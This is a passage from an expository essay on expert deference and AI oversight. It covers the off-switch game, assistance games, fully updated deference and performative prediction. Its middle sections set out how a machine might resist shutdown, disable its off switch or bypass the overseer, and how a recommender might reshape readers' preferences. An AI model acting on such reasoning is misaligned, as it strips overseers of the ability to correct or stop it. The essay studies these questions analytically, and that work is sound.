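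Suppose reading an article takes time worth 2 points to the reader. The first critic recommends about 8 per cent of articles, and the reader loses 0.68 points on each. A reader who relied only on prior opinion, which gives every article an expected worth of 0, would read nothing and lose nothing. If the time were worth only 0.5 points, following the first critic would be worthwhile. Deference to an uncorrected score can therefore be rational when a small benefit is enough to justify acting and irrational when a larger one is needed, even if the critic's method is the same.

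But if the reader only wants the best article on a list, both critics choose the same one. With the heavy-tailed discrepancy, correcting the scores changes the choice too, because a critic who knew that distribution would recommend an article with a score of 3 over one with a score of 8. This critic still satisfies total trust, because each report is again the article's expected worth given its score. Regressional and some extremal failures thus come from trusting a score that nobody has corrected for selection.

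*Robust Delegation*, a chapter of Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, notes that correcting an estimate in this way removes predictable disappointment. The correction can sometimes improve the choice as well. If each score is equally likely to be exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, a ranking by raw score in effect ignores the half of the options that are scored too low. Someone who knows about the errors can tell almost perfectly which scores are too high and which are too low, and can compare all the options. But such an estimate is often impractical to calculate, and its accuracy depends on the assumptions behind it. A critic who halves every score because the errors look normally distributed will fail badly if the errors have a heavy tail.

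### When deferring changes what the expert judges

In the formal comparison, each option has a fixed payoff in each possible state, whoever chooses it, and the reader assigns the same probabilities to the states whether or not they defer. The theory therefore assumes that consulting or obeying the expert does not change what the expert is judging.

Suppose the second critic becomes popular, and thousands of readers start choosing articles by the critic's reports. Publishers now have a reason to write for the critic, and they find headlines and flourishes that raise some scores without improving the articles. The variance of ξ rises from 1 to 3. An article with score M now has an expected worth of M/4, but the critic still reports M/2. The condition fails at every threshold above about 0.61, and articles the critic reports as worth 2 or more are worth 1.19 on average, down from 2.21. The critic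 is as honest as before and uses the same method. The readers had good evidence for trusting the critic, but all of it dates from before the critic became popular.

The essay *Dangers of deference* describes similar effects among people. Those whom others defer to may pretend to have beliefs and intentions, which their followers then adopt. Hype and fraud become easier when people allocate money and influence based on opinions they have taken from others. The problem gets worse if people choose whom to follow by how many followers someone already has.

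Deference can also make a judgement come true. Suppose a widely followed analyst says that a sound bank will fail, and depositors withdraw their money until it does. The analyst has a perfect record on which banks will fail and satisfies total trust on that question. But the bank would have survived if depositors had not followed the analyst. To decide whether to defer, a follower would have to compare what happens if people defer with what happens if they do not. That comparison requires two sets of probabilities, and total trust includes only one. A long record of accurate predictions does not supply the other, because it covers only cases in which people listened.

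### Delegating to an agent with other aims

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to machines whose goals may differ from those of the person they act for. This person, the principal, is deciding whether to delegate to an agent but is uncertain how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match the principal's (alignment), and which options and situations are open to it (reach).

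Herrmann and colleagues distinguish universal delegation, in which the principal hands over every possible decision, from delegation in a particular context. They prove that if the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims, and the range of possible decisions is wide enough, universal delegation is rational only if learning the agent's beliefs and aims would bring the principal to agree with its preferences. Whenever the principal would then prefer one act to another, the agent must prefer it too. The recommender that prefers a flattering column to a careful report fails this test, however accurately it predicts ratings. The condition is extreme because it must hold across such a wide range of decisions, just as Skalse and colleagues' condition was extreme because it required a proxy to be safe across all policies.

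In a narrower context, it can be rational to delegate despite considerable disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who gives rain a 50 per cent chance and an agent who says either 60 or 40 per cent. The principal thinks the agent is far too cautious, and believes it will certainly rain if the agent says 60 and certainly stay dry if the agent says 40. The agent can be left to decide whether to take a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. If x is 0.5, the principal expects the agent to accept exactly when it will rain. If x is 0.9, the agent refuses even after forecasting 60 per cent, when the principal would have accepted on hearing that forecast. But the principal would also have refused at that price without the forecast. Whatever the price, the principal expects to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing without the forecast.

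Delegation can be worthwhile when the agent has access to more options than the principal, even if it is no wiser. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal and the agent have the same beliefs and aims, and each opens a box of unknown content if its expected payoff is at least zero. The principal has access to three boxes, with equally likely payoffs of −6, 3 and 9; −8, −4 and 12; and −10, 2 and 3. The agent may get one of these or one of two better boxes, one containing between 1 and 4 points and the other always containing 5. Herrmann and colleagues calculate a net score, the average loss from wrong decisions minus the average gain from right ones, so lower is better. The principal scores −0.11 and the agent −1.57, which favours delegation. They add that the agent could still be worth using if it charged a fee, which would make its interests partly opposed to the principal's.

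The net score needs care because it counts accepting a winning gamble twice, as a gain and as a loss avoided, but counts refusing a losing gamble only once. A gamble with even chances of winning 3 or losing 4 scores 0.5 if accepted and 1.5 if refused, so the score favours accepting it, although doing so loses half a point on average. Average payoffs are a safer guide. In the box example they agree with the net score. The average is 0.67 for the principal and 1.9 for the agent, so the highest fee worth paying is about 1.23 per box.

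An agent's reach can also be a reason not to defer to it. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation as an option that a machine might have and people lack. In their framework, the decisions that arise can depend on who is in charge, which relaxes part of the assumption that deferring changes nothing. But the framework holds the principal's values fixed, so it can't account for the harm if the agent changes what the principal wants. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that a principal could learn whom to trust by delegating repeatedly and watching the results, but they recommend this only where the stakes are low.

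### Trust between reasoners who are still learning

All these results concern agents whose probabilities are consistent, meaning they have worked out every logical consequence of their beliefs. No person or machine has done this, and this limitation matters most when the expert is much more capable than the person deciding whether to trust it.

*Embedded Agency* uses the term "robust delegation" for the general problem an agent faces when it designs or chooses a more capable successor and wants that successor to pursue its own goals. The successor may be a machine that people build, a machine that another machine builds, or the same agent later on. As MIRI presents it, the problem is difficult for both agents. The first agent cannot state exactly what it wants or check everything a more capable successor does. The successor has to serve goals that may look confused to it, in situations the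 first agent never imagined. Goodhart's Law makes this worse because a capable successor will amplify any error in how the first agent described its goals.

Part of the problem is trusting a successor whose actions the agent cannot predict, as someone might plan a route to a new city and leave the individual steps for later. Standard probability theory models this poorly because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and such an agent could work out in advance what its successor would do. In earlier attempts based on formal proof, agents that trusted their successors because they trusted their own reasoning turned out to be inconsistent, while agents that trusted without a reason could put off a task forever, each time confident that a later self would do it.

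Logical induction is a theory of reasoners that are still working things out. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, defines a logical inductor as a reasoner that sets a price each day for every sentence of arithmetic, as if the sentence were a share, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The price acts as a probability. By definition, no trader who calculates reasonably fast and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits at these prices. An inductor may therefore be wrong for a long time, but it must eventually correct any pattern of error that such a trader could exploit. In the long run, inductors also trust their own future prices in a sense close to the threshold condition. An inductor's present estimate for a sentence, on the assumption that the sentence's later price will be above some level, is at least roughly that level.

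In *Abram Demski*, a description of research projects for prospective fellows, Demski proposes modelling people and machines as two inductors. One represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other the progress of AI. The aim is to find out when the first should come to trust the second. In 2026 Demski and Anson Berns began translating the results of Dorst and colleagues into this setting, which gives them an abstract standard of trustworthiness for assessing particular designs. Berns has concentrated on showing what cannot work, and Demski on what can.

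The notes are provisional. Most of the mathematics came from conversations with AI models, chiefly Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Demski released the notes before reading the Lean proofs or the formal statements of the theorems, and had several times found large gaps between a summary and what Lean had verified. A proof that passes Lean's check is correct, but the theorem it proves may differ from the one in the summary or rest on a poor model of reality. Until Demski and Berns publish the versions they have worked through themselves, the notes are more useful for finding promising questions than as a source of theorems.

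Demski also lists several things the model omits. It uses a decision theory that Demski considers naive, and it deals with what to train a machine to aim at, not with whether the training succeeds. It also ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, the difficulty that the analyst and the bank illustrate. Suppose a machine forecasts whether people will adopt some policy, and they adopt it if the stated probability is high and drop it if it is low. Either forecast would then come true, and no trader could profit by betting against it. A machine that aims only at accuracy has no reason to choose the forecast that is better for the people who follow it.

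## Why a machine might stop deferring to people

A machine can also defer to a human overseer. It has reason to follow the overseer's judgement as long as it expects to do at least as well that way as by following its own. This reason may weaken as the machine learns more about what the overseer wants.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A machine is considering an action that would be worth some amount U to its overseer. The overseer knows U and the machine does not, although the machine's only aim is to get the overseer the best outcome. It has three moves:

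- act at once, bypassing the overseer, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the overseer either allows it, yielding U, or switches the machine off, yielding 0.

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. A faultless overseer would allow the action if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so waiting for the overseer's decision has an expected value of 6.

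In general, let W be the expected gain from the cases in which the action is good (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and L the expected loss from the cases in which it is bad (here 4). Acting is worth W − L and deferring is worth W, so deferring beats the better of the other two moves by the smaller of W and L. This margin is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even when the probability that the action is good is 0.99, deferring is worth 9.9 and acting 9.8.

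The argument holds only if the machine treats the overseer's decision as evidence about U. If lightning hit the switch half the time regardless of the action's worth, waiting would yield only 1, and the machine would do better to act. A machine already certain of U would also learn nothing from waiting. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the paper, explains that a machine with a fixed objective would resist being switched off because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

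The off-switch game is a simple assistance game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the standard assistance game as one in which a human and a machine share a goal, but only the human knows what it is, and the machine has to learn it from the human's behaviour. An older name for assistance games is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

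### When the overseer makes mistakes

Now suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the first example, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The limit falls as the machine becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless overseer | Deferring is better if e is below |
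|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine should defer only if the overseer is less likely to be wrong than the machine's best guess. An overseer who is wrong 5 per cent of the time is worth following in the first three rows but not in the last, although the overseer has not changed.

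When the stakes are unequal, the limit is L/(W + L). If the bad outcome were −500 instead of −10, a machine that was 99 per cent confident would still do better to defer to anyone who erred less than about 34 per cent of the time. So a confident machine can have a strong reason to ask before doing something dangerous, but only if it knows how bad the result could be.

A constant error rate is a crude assumption, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with an overseer who allows an action worth U with probability

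π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable overseer. With β = 5, the overseer misjudges an action worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time and an action worth 1 about 45 per cent of the time. If the machine's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², deferring beats the better of the other moves by

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the overseer overrules the machine's best guess. The term |μ| · P(C) is what the machine would lose if the overseer overruled it at random. The other term is what it gains because the overseer is more likely to allow better actions. The machine therefore has less reason to defer when it is less uncertain (σ² is smaller) or when the overseer is unreliable. This is sometimes appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler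 to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In the same team's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a machine that receives many orders. It uses each order to infer what the overseer wants, then decides whether to obey. They prove that the best possible machine obeys every order only if the overseer is perfectly rational. If the overseer is fallible, the machine obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are in fact best.

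If the machine has the right model of the overseer, its disobedience serves the overseer better than obedience would. If the model leaves out something the overseer cares about, the machine obeys less than it should, whereas irrelevant extra features make it obey more. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving machines more complex models than they seem to need. A machine that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, choosing the preferences that make the orders most probable, should nearly always obey its first order. If it is inclined to refuse, they take this as a warning sign that its model probably lacks something.

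### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI considers this loss of obedience a basic obstacle, known as the problem of fully updated deference. The hope was that a machine would let people switch it off because they know something about its goal that it does not. But according to the essay *updated deference*, the machine would do even better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no reason to keep deferring to them.

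Uncertainty about its goal gives a machine no reason to defer to people if no evidence can resolve that uncertainty. If two candidate goals each have a probability of 0.5 and no observation could tell them apart, the machine will maximise their average, as if that average had been its fixed goal from the start.

It would also be hard to stop the machine from learning which candidate goal is the true one. Deferring is attractive only if people will do fairly well by the true goal, whichever candidate that is. If people behave differently depending on which candidate is true, the machine can learn from their behaviour. If they behave the same way whichever is true and still do well, a capable machine can probably find something that does even better by all the candidates.

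A machine that foresees all this may resist being switched off even before it has learned anything. For the action with a 0.6 chance of being good and an overseer who errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 5. If the machine could disable the switch, study the overseer until it was sure of U and only then decide, its expected value would be 6, minus any value lost through the study. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the overseer's decision is the only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the lack of another source as a third condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty in the machine and reasonably rational decisions by the overseer.

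This matters because the machine's final estimate is still a proxy and may not match the goal. The estimate depends on the rule the designers gave the machine for inferring what people want, and once the machine stops deferring, nobody can stop it from optimising that proxy. Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that has concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. When the programmers try to switch it off, arguing that it can't be sure of the colour, it asks them, they answer red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips.

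A much more ordinary mistake can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a choice between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one system in ten, a sign error turns the formula into 2 + 52θ. The faulty system is still uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so no order from the overseer could change its decision. When θ is 1, the risky action is actually worth −50. The system is faulty and θ is 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which is enough to make the expected value of using these systems negative, whatever the overseer does.

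Adding an off switch that the machine may choose to obey makes no difference, because the faulty machine expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. Forcing it to obey raises the expected value to 0.9. But if the machine can reach its target in a way that stops anyone from using the switch, it does so, and the expected value is negative again. Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain machines cannot replace a working switch, since people need the switch most when they have designed the machine wrongly.

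### How defenders of assistance games reply

Alexander's essay also reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objects that the paperclip machine is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. A machine that started with a broad range of possible goals would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects to find evidence useful enough to justify looking for it, even if it is still uncertain.

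Russell also points out that continuing to observe is itself an action that people might object to, for example if the machine is blocking a railway line. The machine should therefore ask about that too, unless it is sure that observing does no harm. This is a good answer within the game, because a machine that does not know whether its presence is harmful can learn from being told to stop. It is a weaker answer for a machine that has already wrongly concluded that staying on is best.

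Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much a rule for learning values achieves. Russell compares it to an algorithm for finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, and says that writing down a correct one would be real progress compared with guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, but argues that nobody knows such a rule and that a machine with a flawed one would not let people correct it. Russell replies that a small error may be tolerable, because a machine whose estimated goal gave people 99.9 per cent of the achievable value would probably still do far better for them than they could do unaided. Yudkowsky expects any rule people can currently state to have a much larger error.

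Alexander concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that it could never correct. Russell's argument works unless this could happen, in which case Yudkowsky's does.

Other defenders accept that a good assistant will sometimes refuse to be switched off, just as loving parents would not obey a furious toddler who wished them dead. They also expect it to spend a long time learning before it acts. A machine with a billion years to use what it learned could justify spending a thousand of them on a single question that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result. But they concede that nobody knows how to specify the right model of human behaviour, and that even a slightly wrong one might be disastrous.

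In practice, there is also no obvious way to build uncertainty about human values into today's AI systems, because they learn their behaviour from data and developers do not write down the systems' beliefs about their goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Assistance Zero as the first method for solving assistance games at scale. The method gave effective help in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It can evidently handle a huge set of candidate goals, but this does not show that anyone could draw up a set that includes what people want outside a game.

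*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes deference a value of its own, so that it does not depend on the machine being uncertain. The paper also proves that a machine can accept correction without benefiting people, and vice versa.

### Misleading answers and private information

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) challenges three assumptions behind the original theorem: that the machine maximises expected value, that it is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability, and that the overseer's answer perfectly reveals what the overseer wants. Designers may prefer machines that give extra weight to the worst case, and such machines sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic machine would allow for some chance of updating incorrectly. In some situations, it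 should then refuse even free information.

Neth illustrates the third assumption with an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly clear answer is worth 40.5. But W is 40.5 and L only 0.5, so Rob should defer only if Alice's answers are misleading less than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

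Suppose Alice's answers are misleading 2 per cent of the time. If she says no, Rob should think it about 84 per cent likely that she would dislike the hotel, but he should still book it, because the average loss if she dislikes it is 5 and the average gain if she likes it is 45. Hearing her answer would not hurt Rob, but he would book the hotel whatever she said. The original paper likened deferring to gathering information, which never hurts an ideal reasoner. In Neth's example the two differ, because deferring also means giving up the option to overrule the answer.

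The limit of 1.2 per cent applies if Alice is as likely to mislead Rob about a hotel she would love as about one she barely likes. If her mistakes follow the pattern that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, with β = 2, about 2.8 per cent of her answers are wrong. Deferring is then worth 40.4, which is still more than booking, because nearly all of her mistakes concern hotels that hardly matter to her. Neth's figure suits errors that are unrelated to the stakes, such as a garbled message.

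Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably overrule Alice if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But people turned to machines that are uncertain about their goal because they could not specify the right goal, and they may find it just as hard to specify the right initial beliefs.

Even a perfectly rational overseer may not know everything that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, published in 2025, give the example of an assistant that writes code to delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

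| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from the question that the code is modern. If the assistant could tell the user which type it had written, it could always ask, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is among the best policies if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed.

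Partial improvements in what the user knows can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When the user can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues prove that allowing limited messages from the assistant to the user can also reduce deference.

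In all these examples, the assistant bypasses the user only when doing so increases their shared payoff. This concerns Garber and colleagues mainly because the payoff in such a model may not capture everything the user cares about, in which case the assistant bypasses the user to increase a proxy for what the user wants. They also assume that there is a single round, that the user is rational and that giving advice doesn't itself reduce the payoff.

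Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, relax those last three assumptions one at a time and find that each change can make the machine stop deferring. In a game of 100 rounds, a machine that is told to switch off after its first proposal should instead do nothing for that round and propose something else in the next. If asking has a drawback, the machine should sometimes act without asking, since a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. These failures look mild, because the machine typically pauses or asks again and is unlikely to carry out the plan that the overseer rejected. But Freedman and Gleave assume throughout that the machine's model of the overseer is correct, so their results don't show that Carey's faulty system would fail as mildly.

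### Does uncertainty about the goal defeat Goodhart's Law?

Uncertainty might also protect a machine that has stopped deferring, by making it wary of options that merely look good. The argument starts with the optimiser's curse. Suppose a thousand articles are all worth 0, and someone estimates the worth of each with a normal error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest will be about 3.2. Anyone who chooses that article and believes its estimate will be disappointed.

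The Bayesian correction described earlier removes this predictable disappointment by combining each score with a prior, which is what the chooser believed beforehand. It marks noisier scores down further. Suppose the worth of articles has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An article that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected worth of 2, while one that scores 5 with an error variance of 4 has an expected worth of 1, so the correction reverses their order.

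Demski presented this correction as a solution to regressional failure in *Robust Delegation*, but later withdrew the claim because the correction assumes that the prior is right. Suppose the true variance of worth is 0.25 and the chooser is convinced that it is 1. The chooser expects an article that scores 4 to be worth 2, but such articles are worth 0.8 on average. The chooser may never correct this mistake, because no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a variance that the prior rules out.

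Demski suggests requiring calibration, so that the learner corrects any regular gap between its predictions and the results. If the options it rated above 0.99 turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, it would lower its ratings of such options. This deals with much of regressional failure but not extremal failure, because a learner cannot correct its predictions for cases it has hardly ever met.

Stuart Armstrong, who also works on how machines might learn human values, is more optimistic. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he considers an agent that knows its proxy M but has only a vague idea of the discrepancy ξ. If every possible ξ is as likely as its opposite, the discrepancies cancel, the expected goal equals M, and the agent maximises the proxy blindly.

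But people who worry about Goodhart's Law believe something more specific, namely that maximising the proxy is worse than some ordinary default policy. Call the default policy d and the proxy-maximising policy m. Then G(m) < G(d), and since G = M − ξ,

ξ(m) − ξ(d) > M(m) − M(d).

This condition requires the discrepancy to grow by more than the proxy does. ξ and its opposite can't both satisfy it, so the possibilities no longer cancel out and the agent no longer simply maximises M. In Armstrong's example, a factory counts straight pieces of metal as a proxy for the number of nails. Under the opposite discrepancy, the true goal would be to maximise twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. The condition is also stricter for more powerful agents, because they can raise M further.

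Suppose the recommender's default policy earns an average rating of 6 with no discrepancy. Flattering columns earn 9, and the recommender assigns equal probability to discrepancies of 5 and −5, so it expects the columns to be worth 9. If it learns that maximising ratings is worse than the default, the discrepancy must be 5. The columns are then worth 4, and the recommender keeps to the default.

A reader of Armstrong's essay objected that such a small piece of information cannot help much. Suppose a slightly different set of flattering columns earns 8.9 and has its own unknown discrepancy, again equally likely to be 5 or −5. The recommender has learned nothing about those columns, so it expects them to be worth 8.9 and chooses them. Armstrong agrees that the argument is not enough to identify the goal, and hopes that adding more of what people know about their values will be.

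### Whether the true goal is among the candidates

Demski doubts that this will be enough, because the average of many slightly wrong goals is usually another slightly wrong goal, and a machine can over-optimise it like any other proxy. Suppose the recommender gives a weight of 0.4 to the theory that the reader wants to be well informed and 0.6 to the theory that the reader wants to be entertained. It has three options, each scored from 0 to 1 on both theories:

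| Option | Informed | Entertained | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reports only | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Flattering columns only | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A mixture | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The machine chooses only flattering columns. If the reader wants to be informed, having the true goal on the list makes no difference. Demski argues that in the worst case, the true goal needs a weight of more than one half to be guaranteed any influence. Real cases should be better, because plausible theories must all fit the same human behaviour and will therefore agree on a lot.

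One reply to Demski was that the machine would ask people. If even one plausible theory gives a plan a very low score, it is worth finding out whether that theory is true. But asking uses resources, and each further question is less useful, so the machine will eventually stop asking and act on the theories that remain. If it is searching for the highest average score, it then has a reason to try unfamiliar options on which those theories differ, since some of them may give those options extremely high scores that outweigh the rest.

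The main disputed premise is that the machine's prior gives reasonable weight to the true goal. Statisticians use the term "realisability" for the requirement that the prior contain the truth. Carey's faulty system violates this requirement, and so does a machine whose model leaves out something people care about. Russell's defence of assistance games needs at least an approximate version of the premise. Demski thinks the premise is unrealistic, because the world is far more complicated than any set of hypotheses that a machine inside it could represent, and because people may not have a single true goal.

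Armstrong's reply to Demski accepts that realisability is necessary and proposes to guarantee it by defining a person's goal as whatever a specified procedure produces from observations of that person, given explicit assumptions about how behaviour reveals values. If the machine considers a large enough set of possible results, the right one must be among them. Armstrong agrees that using what people know about their uncertainty reduces the effects of Goodhart's Law, but leaves open whether it can remove them completely.

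This makes the premise true, but it also makes the outcome depend on the procedure. If the procedure for interpreting people is flawed, the machine will converge on the wrong goal with no evidence of the error. This is Yudkowsky's objection to Russell.

Armstrong also suggests a different way to combine the candidates. If an outcome is roughly as good as its worst feature among those people care about, the machine should protect every feature that might matter and not trade one away for another. Demski mentions a similar rule, which raises each candidate's score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. In the recommender's case, both rules favour the mixture because each of the other two options scores zero on one theory.

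With rules of this kind, the prior may not need to contain the true goal. It may be enough that every plan that is unacceptable under the true goal is also unacceptable under at least one candidate goal. This requirement is weaker than realisability, but it helps only if a single candidate can rule out a plan, which is not the case for a machine that maximises a weighted average.

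## Changing the environment to suit the agent

A machine that is uncertain which of several goals people have must learn the answer from their behaviour, which it may also be able to change. For example, a recommender that is uncertain whether its reader wants to be informed or entertained could supply flattering columns until the reader wants only to be entertained. It would then be certain of the reader's wishes, correct about them and highly rated. Only someone who compared the reader's present wishes with the original ones would notice the problem.

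### What counts as steering

An agent is steering if it changes its environment because the change raises its own score. We can test for this by imagining that its action still changed the reader but that the change no longer affected the score. If the agent would act the same way, it is not steering. An agent can steer without having a plan or understanding what it is doing. It is also steering if a training process kept a habit because the habit's effect on the environment raised the score.

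Many tasks require an agent to change the world. When a collision-warning system in a car predicts a crash, the driver brakes and the prediction turns out false. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses this example to show that a learning system can alter its own future data in a way everyone wants. The system's makers built it to change what drivers do, and every crash it prevents makes its predictions look worse, so it is not changing its environment to suit itself.

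A side effect is a change that an agent causes but that does not explain why it acted. A recommender might offer an article on chess because the reader will enjoy it today, and leave the reader with a lasting interest in chess. Side effects can be serious. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for asthma patients because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on the model and treated these patients less aggressively, it would harm them, although the harm would not improve the model's score.

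An agent can also leave the world alone and adapt to it, as the recommender does when it supplies flattery to a reader who already likes it. Kirsh's *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* makes the contrast with steering precise by treating a task as a network of states, some of them successful end points, connected by actions. An action inside the task moves the agent from one state to another, while an action outside the task changes the network, for example by removing a difficult starting point. The recommender acts inside its task when it chooses an article from today's list, and outside it when it makes the reader easier to please.

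One method Kirsh describes, "Just Say No", is to refuse hard cases. A beaver that rejects a difficult stream and looks for an easier one improves its average results without building any better. A recommender could do the same by driving away readers whose ratings are hard to predict. An old investment fraud relies on a similar trick. The fraudster sends opposite forecasts to two groups of people, drops the group that received the wrong one, divides the rest and repeats. The last few recipients have seen only correct forecasts, which looks like excellent evidence for deferring to the fraudster, who knows nothing about the market.

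### Making the world steady

Steering can also mean keeping things as they are. In the early 1990s, several AI planning researchers recommended something close to this. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, observed that learning works only in a reasonably stable environment, and that people have imposed much of the stability they take for natural, often to make their own planning and learning easier. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, extended this to machines, arguing that an agent that acts in the same place for a long time can create and maintain regularities instead of having to discover them. Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995), in *The stabilization of environments*, took up the same idea in a longer paper.

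Someone who always hangs their keys on the same hook never has to search for them. A household robot that returns every mug to the same shelf can make tea with one simple plan and never needs to learn another. The robot keeps the kitchen steady because this improves its own performance. That is steering by the definition above, though the household will probably be glad of it.

The household may be less happy if the robot goes further. Guests, children and anyone who cooks move mugs, so a robot scored on how reliably it makes tea would do better if fewer people used the kitchen. Kirsh makes a similar point about animals. A stone left where it is handy for cracking nuts may also alert predators, so a change that helps an animal with one task can be a mistake once its other tasks are considered.

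This complicates the idea that an agent should stabilise its environment. The planning researchers wanted to preserve the conditions under which an agent's plans succeed, whereas someone who worries about Goodhart's Law wants to preserve the conditions under which a proxy follows the goal. These aims can conflict. Telling a recommender to keep a reader's behaviour stable would encourage it to produce a reader who opens the same kind of column at the same time every morning. That reader is easy to predict, whether or not their ratings still reflect what the columns are worth.

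### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give an exact model of a system that affects its own data. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the predictor's settings, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people use a predictor with those settings. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the predictor does on a case Z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the predictor itself produces:

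PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(Z; θ)].

A predictor is performatively optimal if its settings make PR(θ) as low as possible. It is performatively stable, with settings θ_S, if

θ_S minimises E_{Z∼D(θ_S)}[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ.

A predictor is stable if no other predictor would better fit the data it has produced. It is optimal if no alternative would have a lower loss when each is tested on the data it would itself produce. Making people easier to predict can therefore help a predictor count as optimal, because it lowers the loss, but it does not help a predictor count as stable.

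Companies commonly deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new predictor to the data that the last one produced and then repeating the process. A stable predictor is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable predictor if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how sensitive the data are to the predictor, so that if the settings move by some distance, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that distance. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is the least curvature the loss can have, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the settings or the data change. For the squared error of a single predicted number, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε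 < 1, which means that people must respond to a change in the prediction by less than the change itself.

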